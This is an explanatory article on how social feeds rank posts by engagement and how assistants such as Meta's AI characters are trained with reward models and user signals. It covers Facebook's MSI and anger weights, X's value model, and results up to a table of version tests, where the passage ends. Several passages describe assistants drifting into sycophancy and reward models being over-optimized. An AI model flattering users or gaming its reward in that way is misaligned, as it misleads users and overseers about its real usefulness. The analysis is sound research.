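# What Feed Ranking Teaches About Aligning AI Assistants Inside Social Platforms

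## How feeds are ranked, how assistants are trained, and where the two meet

A social media feed is the stream of posts that Instagram, Facebook, X or TikTok shows a person who opens the app. Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so software called a recommender system picks some and orders them, mostly by predicting what that person will click, like, answer or watch. Several companies with big feeds now also run assistants, which are conversational AI systems that answer, chat or act for a user. Meta has Meta AI and Muse, X has Grok, and Snapchat has My AI.

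Outsiders can study how feeds have gone wrong through experiments, leaked documents, audits and court testimony. Assistants inside social apps are newer, and there is much less evidence about them. Whether the evidence about feeds applies to assistants depends partly on how similarly the two are built.

Early recommenders relied on ratings rather than engagement. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers, platform staff and journalists, traces them to systems like GroupLens, which in the 1990s collected readers' ratings of Usenet forum posts and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Most people would not bother to rate things, so designers turned to behaviour they could log without asking. Clicks, comments, time spent and return visits became engagement proxies, which are measurable behaviours that stand in for what the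 user values. These proxies are imperfect because, for example, people click on clickbait headlines and are then disappointed, and a click count does not separate those clicks from clicks on posts they valued.

### What happens when someone opens a feed

X has published an unusually detailed description of a working feed. It released the code of its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and explains the pipeline in the notes to that code, which it updated in May (X, 2026).

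When a user requests a feed, the system fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, taking recent posts by followed accounts from a store in memory and using a similarity search to find posts by accounts the user doesn't follow. For this search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted keywords.

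Next comes the prediction step. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates for each remaining post the probability of fifteen behaviours, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. A weighted sum turns these into one number:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

This formula, called the value model, combines predicted behaviours into the single score that orders the feed. On X, likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The choice of weights strongly affects the ranking. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A more quarrelsome post, with chances of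 4%, 4% and 0.4%, scores 0.04 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.24 and ranks higher, although fewer people would like it and four times as many would report it.

X then lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A last filter removes spam, gore and other forbidden material, and a separate module inserts ads.

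Platforms filter forbidden material with enforcement classifiers, models that estimate whether a post breaks a rule and trigger its removal or demotion. In an assistant, the same kind of model checks prompts and responses and can trigger a refusal. A classifier's precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and its recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it flags. If 200 posts break the rule and the classifier flags 100 posts, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Platforms also estimate prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts or the share of all messages that break a rule. Prevalence measured by views depends on how many people see the posts that the classifier misses.

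The system logs whatever the user does with the resulting feed. This activity becomes part of the history used for the next request, and engineers can retrain the model on it. This feedback loop is the source of the worry about filter bubbles, in which personalization narrows what a person sees and supposedly reinforces their existing views.

Companies decide on many pipeline changes with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the changed product and analysts compare them with users who keep the old one. To measure slow effects, companies withhold a change from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout, for months. They may also set guardrail metrics, which a launch must not worsen beyond a set limit. Those limits matter to the platform's integrity team, which measures and reduces harms from the platform's content and design.

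### How an assistant comes to answer as it does

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers train a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment in text that runs to trillions of fragments, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue any text fluently but has no consistent way of responding to users.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare full account of the later stages of training from inside a social media company. It describes the models behind the user-made AI characters on Meta's apps. Meta trained these models for engagement, so their training goals may differ from those of Meta AI or Muse, but the sequence of steps is the usual one. The team started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had already pretrained.

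Fine-tuning on examples teaches the model to imitate good conversations. Nie and colleagues took prompts from internal testers and real traffic, had candidate models write several responses to each, and kept the highest-scoring response if its score cleared a threshold. They mixed in examples of safe behaviour, examples of using tools such as image generation, and some of Llama's own fine-tuning data.

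The scores come from a reward model, a model that engineers train to score an assistant's responses and then use to steer the assistant's training. Its raw material is comparison. Annotators read a conversation with two possible responses, A and B, and pick the better one. Training then fits a scoring function $r$ so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

where $x$ is the context: the standing instructions plus the conversation so far. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for either response, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The fit to human taste is rough. In one of the team's experiments, a trained reward model picked the response that three annotators had unanimously preferred only about 71% of the time, against 67% before that training. A company can also train models to predict user signals, the behaviour of real users logged in the product, such as a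 thumbs-up or continuing the conversation, and add those predictions to the score.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model is meant to prevent over-optimization, which means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stands for stalls or falls. A reward model with 71% accuracy makes many errors that training can exploit. If annotators or users prefer responses that agree with them, those errors can reward sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

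The system prompt and memory also shape an assistant's behaviour without any retraining. The system prompt is text that the company places before every conversation, with instructions on tone, rules and available tools. Memory is a store of facts about the user that the software adds to later conversations.

Then the company deploys the model. In Meta's character product, classifiers reject unsafe prompts and responses as they occur, and each new model has to pass automated checks and a review by people trying to make it misbehave. Typically, 10% of traffic goes to the new model and 10% to the old one, and the team reviews the results after a week. The team filters logged conversations for privacy and safety, then takes prompts from them for the next round. Nie and colleagues repeated this cycle fifteen times.

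### The two loops side by side

| Stage | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Posts by other people | Text that the model writes |
| Prediction | Chance of each user behaviour | Annotators' preference, sometimes user signals |
| Combined score | Value model | Reward model, alone or with other scorers |
| When the score acts | At every request | During training |
| Source of personalization | History of engagement | Conversation, memory, user's instructions |
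| Enforcement | Removal or demotion of posts | Blocked prompts, refusals |
| Feedback | Logged behaviour | Logged conversations and user signals |
| Launch decision | A/B test | Offline evaluation, review and A/B test |

The difference in the fourth row matters in practice because an engineer who dislikes the effect of a weight in a value model can change it, and the next request will return posts in a different order. A preference that an assistant learned through reinforcement learning is spread across billions of parameters, so the company can only counteract it with a new system prompt or train the model again. The first row also matters because a value model can promote only what somebody has already posted, whereas a reward model shapes what the assistant writes for each reader.

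Both loops also evaluate items one at a time. X scores each post independently of the other candidates, and Meta's team optimized only the final response in a fixed conversation. Partnership on AI criticized this practice in feeds because a system that learns from single items cannot learn what makes a good mix. Conversations have the same problem over time, since each reply may be fine even when months of replies, taken together, are not.

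At several points a company can apply the same thing to both businesses.

The metric is the easiest part for feeds and assistants to share. Nie and colleagues measured "breadth", the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and "depth", the total engagement per user among those who engaged. Neither formula is specific to conversation, so an analyst could compute both for short videos. The launch process can be shared too, since a one-week comparison of random groups works equally well for a ranking change and a new chat model. Meta's launch announcement for Muse names no metric for judging updates, so it is unclear whether the company will use one like these.

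Muse already connects to a user's Facebook and Instagram profiles for context, as Hutchinson reported at its launch (*Meta launches Muse personal AI*, 2026). For data moving in the other direction, Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse does not share conversations with the company's ad systems, and it lets users opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models.

On X, the overlap between feed and assistant extends to the company behind them. xAI, which develops Grok, published the feed's code under its own account, and the trade site Social Media Today reported that xAI's servers now manage the feed algorithm. The ranking model is a port of Grok-1, an early version of Grok, adapted for recommendation. X therefore documents a shared design, but not that the chatbot and the feed run on the same model. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German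 media research institute, cautions that Grok's role in ranking remains unclear even with the code available.

### The products in late 2026

Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, has the widest documented reach. Meta reported with its third-quarter results in October 2025 that the chatbot had more than 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. That figure is over a year old.

Muse is the newer product and does more. Meta announced it on September 8, 2026 as a personal agent that can browse the web, fill in forms, send email and make purchases, asking for approval before sensitive steps. It remembers details, makes suggestions unprompted and keeps working after the user closes the app. It is for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), and free for most of them. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse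 AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Meta's apps had 3.64 billion daily users, according to the same article, so the number of Muse accounts was less than 0.3% of that figure, and some account holders may not use Muse regularly.

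Meta has since moved Muse closer to the feed. On November 24 it began adding the agent to Instagram's direct messages in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore, where it appears as an ordinary chat thread (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Brings Muse Into Instagram DMs*). Users can send it a post and ask for an itinerary or a price comparison. Instagram will also prompt people to have Muse sort through their saved posts (Bell, 2026, *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram*), so saving a post, a classic engagement proxy, can now also lead them to the assistant.

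The AI characters are a separate Meta product, open to the public since July 2024. Users design a character with a name, traits and instructions, and others can chat with it on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Nie and colleagues describe the audience only as "millions". Grok works inside X both as a private chatbot and as an account that answers users in public threads. X's notes on its feed don't include a count of Grok's users. Snapchat's My AI, introduced in 2023, appears among the user's chats with friends.

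### Three grades of transfer

Before chatbots were common, researchers treated recommenders as an alignment problem, the problem of making a system pursue what people actually value. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argued that work on feeds would help with more powerful AI because the two share technical sub-problems. They already counted personal assistant software as a marginal kind of recommender. In *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2020), Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell connected alignment research with the practical engineering of recommenders.

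However, feeds and assistants can share a sub-problem without sharing a failure. Transfer, meaning that a feed failure recurs in an assistant, happens only if the cause of the failure is also present in the assistant. Transfer has three grades, and each grade applies to a particular failure in a particular product.

Transfer is *observed* when the cause is present and someone has documented the failure in an assistant, as with over-optimization. The reward model for user traffic rated version 12 of Meta's character model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65%, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. Engagement is only a proxy for user benefit, so the drop doesn't show whether users were worse off.

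Transfer is *predicted* when the cause is present but nobody has yet documented the result. Feed companies have long offered settings for changing what users see, but platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only one or two percent of users ever adjust one. Vendrov and Nixon attributed this to the mental effort of managing such preferences. Muse's settings for access, memory and training data take effort too. Most users will probably leave them alone, so Meta's defaults would apply to most people, but nobody has yet counted how many users change them.

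A problem with feeds is *not expected* to transfer to an assistant when its cause is absent there. A false post can reach millions because readers repost it and the value model scores posts higher when people are likely to repost them. A reply in a private Muse thread has one reader, and no ranking system distributes it. Grok's public replies on X are ordinary posts, so reposts and ranking can spread them too.

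## Engagement as the ranking target of feeds

Companies rank feeds by predicted behaviour partly because they can log behaviour for almost every user and post, whereas few people give ratings. They also have a business reason, since, as Partnership on AI points out, nobody uses a system that produces no engagement, whether ads, subscriptions or donations fund it. Engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest news organizations such as the BBC.

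### Putting a price on a comment

Predictions about different behaviours often favour different posts. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, gives the example of a user who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. To rank the two posts, Facebook uses the weights in its value model, which set how much a like counts relative to a comment.

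Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reshare 5 and a comment 15, and the system is comparing two posts:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.025 + 0.15 = 0.275 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.59 |

Post B wins easily, although users are two and a half times as likely to like post A. If all three weights were 1, A would win by 0.115 to 0.09. The predictions are the same either way and could be perfectly accurate. The order depends on somebody's judgement about how much a comment is worth. The formula also ignores what the comments say, so three comments per hundred views count the same whether they are congratulations or part of a fight.

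Real weights can be more lopsided than these. In the formula that Twitter published before it became X, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, according to Social Media Today, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* adds that negative feedback, such as marking a tweet as uninteresting, also had a high weight, which gave users some way to correct their feeds. But the score depends on each weight multiplied by the probability of the behaviour, and replies are much rarer than likes, so a large weight doesn't by itself make a behaviour decisive.

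### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking weights is the best documented. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and they continued to post less about their own lives. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes a data scientist who wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect that professional video was part of the problem. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall, but he did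 not mention the decline in engagement. Improving well-being and reversing that decline are compatible motives, and one employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

The new target was a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used the results of experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The metric's weights therefore reflected both how meaningful people said the feedback was and how much it kept them posting.

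At launch, a like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. The accounts differ on event invitations. Metz, citing an internal note from December 2017, gives 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger earned 9 points.

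A comment counted as "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens (words or pieces of words), so a five-word insult could qualify. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research seemed limited because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

The change worked at first by its own measure. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined as Zuckerberg had predicted. But a November 2019 research note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the feed among the things that rose during 2018. The two findings may refer to different measures, since people can spend more time in the feed but less on Facebook as a whole. The gains also varied by country and faded. By April 2018 the metric was reducing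 the number of daily Android users in India, and by September Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

Users were less pleased than the metric suggested. Facebook's data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, as Facebook had hoped. But the formula also rewarded reshares and comments on material from far outside a user's circle, and internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

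In November 2018 a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments underneath were more negative. The same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, because an outrageous headline could produce both. The correlation is still a problem for a formula that scores comments by their length and number. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they were adapting to what the new formula rewarded.

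Staff trying to repair the formula paid particular attention to "downstream MSI", a component that raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or reshare it further down a chain of reshares. A user could therefore see a post partly because of what strangers were predicted to do with it later. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. An internal Facebook plan proposed removing predicted downstream sharing from the ranking of all content, because the classifier that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at high risk of unrest. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change, according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems. But she wrote that the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff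 with MSI impact", even though the metric had begun as a stand-in for users' well-being.

Facebook disputed the larger conclusions. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that the company had an integrity team for that reason. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because ranking already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had run three tests of the new scale before launch. Stone's point is fair, but the internal researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded divisive posts.

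In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news became less visible on the platform over the following years. Facebook still relies heavily on users' behaviour to rank posts. Meta's description of the system, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), lists predictions such as how likely a user is to scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or follow a link and stay on the other site.

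### The anger reaction

The effect of a single weight is easiest to see in the emoji reactions, because their weights in the formula changed most visibly. Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" beside the like button in 2016. In 2017 it began counting each of them as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and signalled a stronger emotional impression.

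Before the 2018 launch, at least one employee asked colleagues whether the weights would favour controversy, according to a news report reproduced by Canal Meio. The employee suggested that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a post about a political fistfight would get angry faces and five times the distribution. Colleagues answered that this was possible. Zuckerberg had meanwhile told a user who wanted a dislike button to use the angry face. Because angry faces increased a post's distribution, anyone who followed that advice was prompting the system to show more of what they disliked.

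The weight of an angry reaction, counted in likes, changed as follows:

| Period | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| During 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on civic and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Proposals to give the emojis different weights circulated that year, but the company held back because it was reluctant to judge some emotions as worth more than others, although weighting them equally was also a judgement. In 2020, Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and had asked the communications department which figure would be easier to defend in public.

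After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity did not change. This is the most direct evidence in the leaked documents that the weight had done harm, because the change came from Facebook and not from users' tastes. It also suggests that keeping the weight above zero had added little or no activity.

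Reason (2021) objected that press coverage had left out the other emojis. "Love" had the same weight as "angry" for years, and people used it 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry", so it contributed about 25 times as many points. This is a good objection to the idea that Facebook's formula mainly promoted anger. It is a weaker objection to the internal findings, because angry reactions were concentrated on a small class of posts and could raise those posts' ranking a lot without adding much to the total. That would also explain why removing angry reactions from the formula improved what people saw without reducing activity.

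Other weights caused similar problems. Merrill and Oremus found that Facebook tended to set very high weights for features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could count up to 600 times as much, which, according to an internal document, helped some low-quality videos go viral extremely quickly. Facebook capped the figure at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Until late 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as 15 likes.

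### YouTube's three targets

YouTube changed what it measured, whereas Facebook had mostly changed the weights. In its early years, YouTube recommended videos largely by how likely people were to click on them. Misleading titles and thumbnails did well because a viewer who gave up after five seconds counted the same as one who watched to the end. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, which corrected that fault, but an hour that a viewer later regrets still counts the same as an hour they were glad to have spent.

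YouTube then began asking some users how satisfied they were with its recommendations. Few people answer such surveys, so recommender designers usually train a model on the answers they get to predict how everyone else would have answered. Partnership on AI explains that the predicted answer can go into the scoring formula with its own weight, alongside clicks and likes. YouTube therefore added satisfaction surveys to its ranking without removing engagement. The predictions also depend on who responds, and some kinds of people answer surveys much more readily than others.

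### What Twitter users said they wanted

Leaked documents come from inside one company, and outsiders can't rerun its tests. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied a working feed from outside. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline. They also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without first scrolling through them. The random order makes the comparison fair, but the study is not an A/B test, because each person saw tweets from both sets.

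Comparing the ranked timeline with a chronological one separates the effect of Twitter's choices from the effect of the user's own. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order, but ranking added to the anger users saw. The differences below are in standard deviations, which here measure how much ratings varied within the chronological timeline.

| Compared with the chronological timeline | Difference |
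|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Internal experiments at Twitter had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. In a study by Milli and colleagues, participants barely preferred the ranked tweets overall to those they would have seen in time order, and they liked the ranked political tweets less. They also felt somewhat worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets, though this was an immediate reaction to single tweets.

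The researchers also built an exploratory third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest scorers out of about twenty. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the participant's political opponents and hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, since the pool had only about twenty tweets and about half of them were selected for engagement.

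The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and rating tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. The study also covered only one point in time, and the platform has since changed its ranking. It is still strong evidence on the narrow question of whether engagement differed from users' stated wishes in a real feed. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results for the content of the tweets were similar when GPT-4, a language model, did the labeling.

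### Using a product more while valuing it less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains mathematically how people can spend more time on something they don't prefer. In its example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

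Kleinberg and colleagues model a user scrolling through a series of items as having two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to each item and carries on if it appeals, which happens with probability $p$. The reflective one, "system 2", decides whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. System 2 gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. With each item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

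A session therefore has two phases. System 2 gets something out of the first, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. In the second it wants to leave, but the user keeps scrolling until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

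as long as $S$ is not negative. If it would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app, so both are zero.

The term with $p$ adds to the session length and subtracts from the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$. Without any impulsive scrolling, the user sees 10 items and gets a net value of 5. If the platform finds content with $p = 0.5$, the session grows to 11 items and the value falls to 4. At $p = 0.8$, the session grows to 14 items and the value falls to 1. At $p = 0.85$, the value would be below zero, so the user quits altogether. A platform watching session length would see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly left, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only $p$ can change, the content that maximizes session length leaves the user with a net value of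 exactly zero.

Better content can produce the same session length. With $p = 0$ and $q$ raised to about 0.93, the user also sees 14 items but gets a value of 7 instead of 1. The platform cannot distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

The two kinds of change often come together, because gripping content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose that $\bar v$ rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to $p$. The user's net value then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, with sessions of 11 items. Sessions keep getting longer up to about 19 items, by which point net value has fallen to zero. This is a simple example of over-optimization. Engagement is a good guide to net value only up to the peak, and the session data don't show where the peak is.

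The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and has no advertisers. It mistakenly infers what people want from what they do, so a subscription service that judged itself by session length could go wrong in the same way. The model is theoretical and makes strong assumptions, including that users know in advance exactly how much a visit will be worth to them. This foresight keeps $S$ from going below zero. Real people misjudge a visit's worth, and some probably keep returning to a product that leaves them worse off.

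### What happens without ranking

Engagement still has some value as evidence. When $p$ is zero in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions mean happier users, and many posts do little to keep people scrolling against their better judgment. Users slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall, even though they disliked the political ones, which suggests that the ranking did reasonably well with everything else.

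The obvious alternative is to show posts in the order they were written, which Facebook still offers as an option. Time order has a bias of its own, since an account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much of the feed as one that posts once. It also gives a close friend's wedding no more prominence than a shop's daily offer.

*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a May 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee asked whether ranking was good and answered "Probably". The employee wrote that use fell immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off. But the employee also argued that ranking gave people little reason to decline a friend request, because the system would hide a dull friend's posts anyway. People therefore collected friends they hardly knew, became less inclined to share anything personal,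 and gave bad content more routes to spread. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

A few months earlier, in February 2018, a Facebook researcher had almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reports the results from a leaked document, and *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (Techdirt, 2021) quotes them at length. Engagement dropped significantly. People hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Ranking had limited such posts because users regularly complained about them.

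People in the test also spent more time scrolling, apparently because they had to search for anything interesting. They saw more ads as a result, so Facebook earned more from them. The gain might not have lasted, since frustrated users may eventually leave, but a company that judged the change by short-term scrolling time or ad revenue would have launched it.

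## Engagement signals in the training of assistants

Companies can also train assistants on engagement, and two teams at Meta have described doing so. Nie and colleagues did this with the company's AI characters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of Meta AI, the general chatbot, to attract heart reactions. Neither report covers Muse.

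### How Meta trained its characters

The character team aimed to increase the breadth and depth of engagement, roughly how often people chat and how much. Nie and colleagues contrast this with most assistants, whose makers mainly want them to be knowledgeable, helpful, truthful and harmless. Training cannot maximize engagement directly, because engagement can be measured only from the behaviour of many people over days, and no formula links it to the wording of one reply. The team therefore trained reward models as proxies for engagement, used them to improve the chat model, and tested the result on real users.

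Each cycle starts with logged conversations. After the privacy and safety filters, software removes near-duplicates and the team adjusts the mix. At least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter, and no more than 3% of the conversations may come from any one character.

Annotators rank pairs of responses by how engaging they are, either after reading a logged conversation or while chatting with the character themselves. They also flag responses that refuse harmless requests or repeat stock phrases. In a separate exercise, they mildly provoke the character, mark responses that contradict its description, and write a better one if both responses fail.

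These rankings train two reward models. The "pointwise" model gives each response its own score $r$. Training minimizes the loss

$$L_{\text{pointwise}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the context, $y_c$ the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most. The "pairwise" model reads both responses together and produces a single number $s$, which is high if the first response looks better:

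$$L_{\text{pairwise}} = -\big[t\log\sigma(s) + (1-t)\log(1-\sigma(s))\big]$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. The team randomizes the order of the two responses so that position carries no information. Reinforcement learning uses the pointwise scores. Evaluation uses both models, in the hope that a response that exploits one model's errors will not exploit the other's.

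Other models each predict the chance of one user signal after a response: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, or writing feedback. The team used only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up, and only to help choose examples for fine-tuning. The main reward came from annotators' preferences rather than user signals, but the annotators were judging how engaging a response was, and users' behaviour in the A/B test was the main measure of each new model's success.

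The team picked fine-tuning examples by rejection sampling, keeping only the best-scoring of several responses. Some of the responses came from models with 405 billion parameters, so the deployed model could learn from a larger one. Meta did not deploy the 405-billion-parameter models because the 70-billion-parameter versions are more efficient to run.

The choice of prompts for reinforcement learning mattered a lot. Prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than prompts from older versions' conversations. The team also wanted prompts that the model handled badly. Picking those with the lowest average scores produced four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations scored lower whatever their quality, so the team instead picked prompts whose possible responses varied widely in score.

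Some of the gains came from features rather than wording. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, in which the character could send pictures unasked, added 2.1%, though it included other improvements.

### Breadth, depth and the results

For user $i$ on day $d$ of the test, let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if the user engaged and 0 if not. Let $S_i$ be the user's total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and let $A_i$ be 1 if that total is above zero. For a group of $n$ users and a test lasting $|D|$ days,

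$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

The lift is the percentage by which the group with the new model exceeds the group with the old one.

Depth can mislead on its own because it leaves out everyone who did not engage. In an invented example, 40 casual users send 5 messages each and 10 devoted users send 40 each, so depth is 600/50, or 12 messages per user. If a new model leads 20 of the casual users to stop sending messages and changes nothing else, depth rises to 500/30, or about 16.7, even though the total number of messages falls. Breadth would also fall, so the two metrics should be read together.

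Eight versions went through such tests after the public launch. In the table, a dagger marks changes too small to distinguish from zero with 95% confidence. The win rates show how often the pointwise reward model scored the new version's response above its predecessor's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%† | +3.5%† | 52.2% | 49.7% |
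| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%† | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1%† | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
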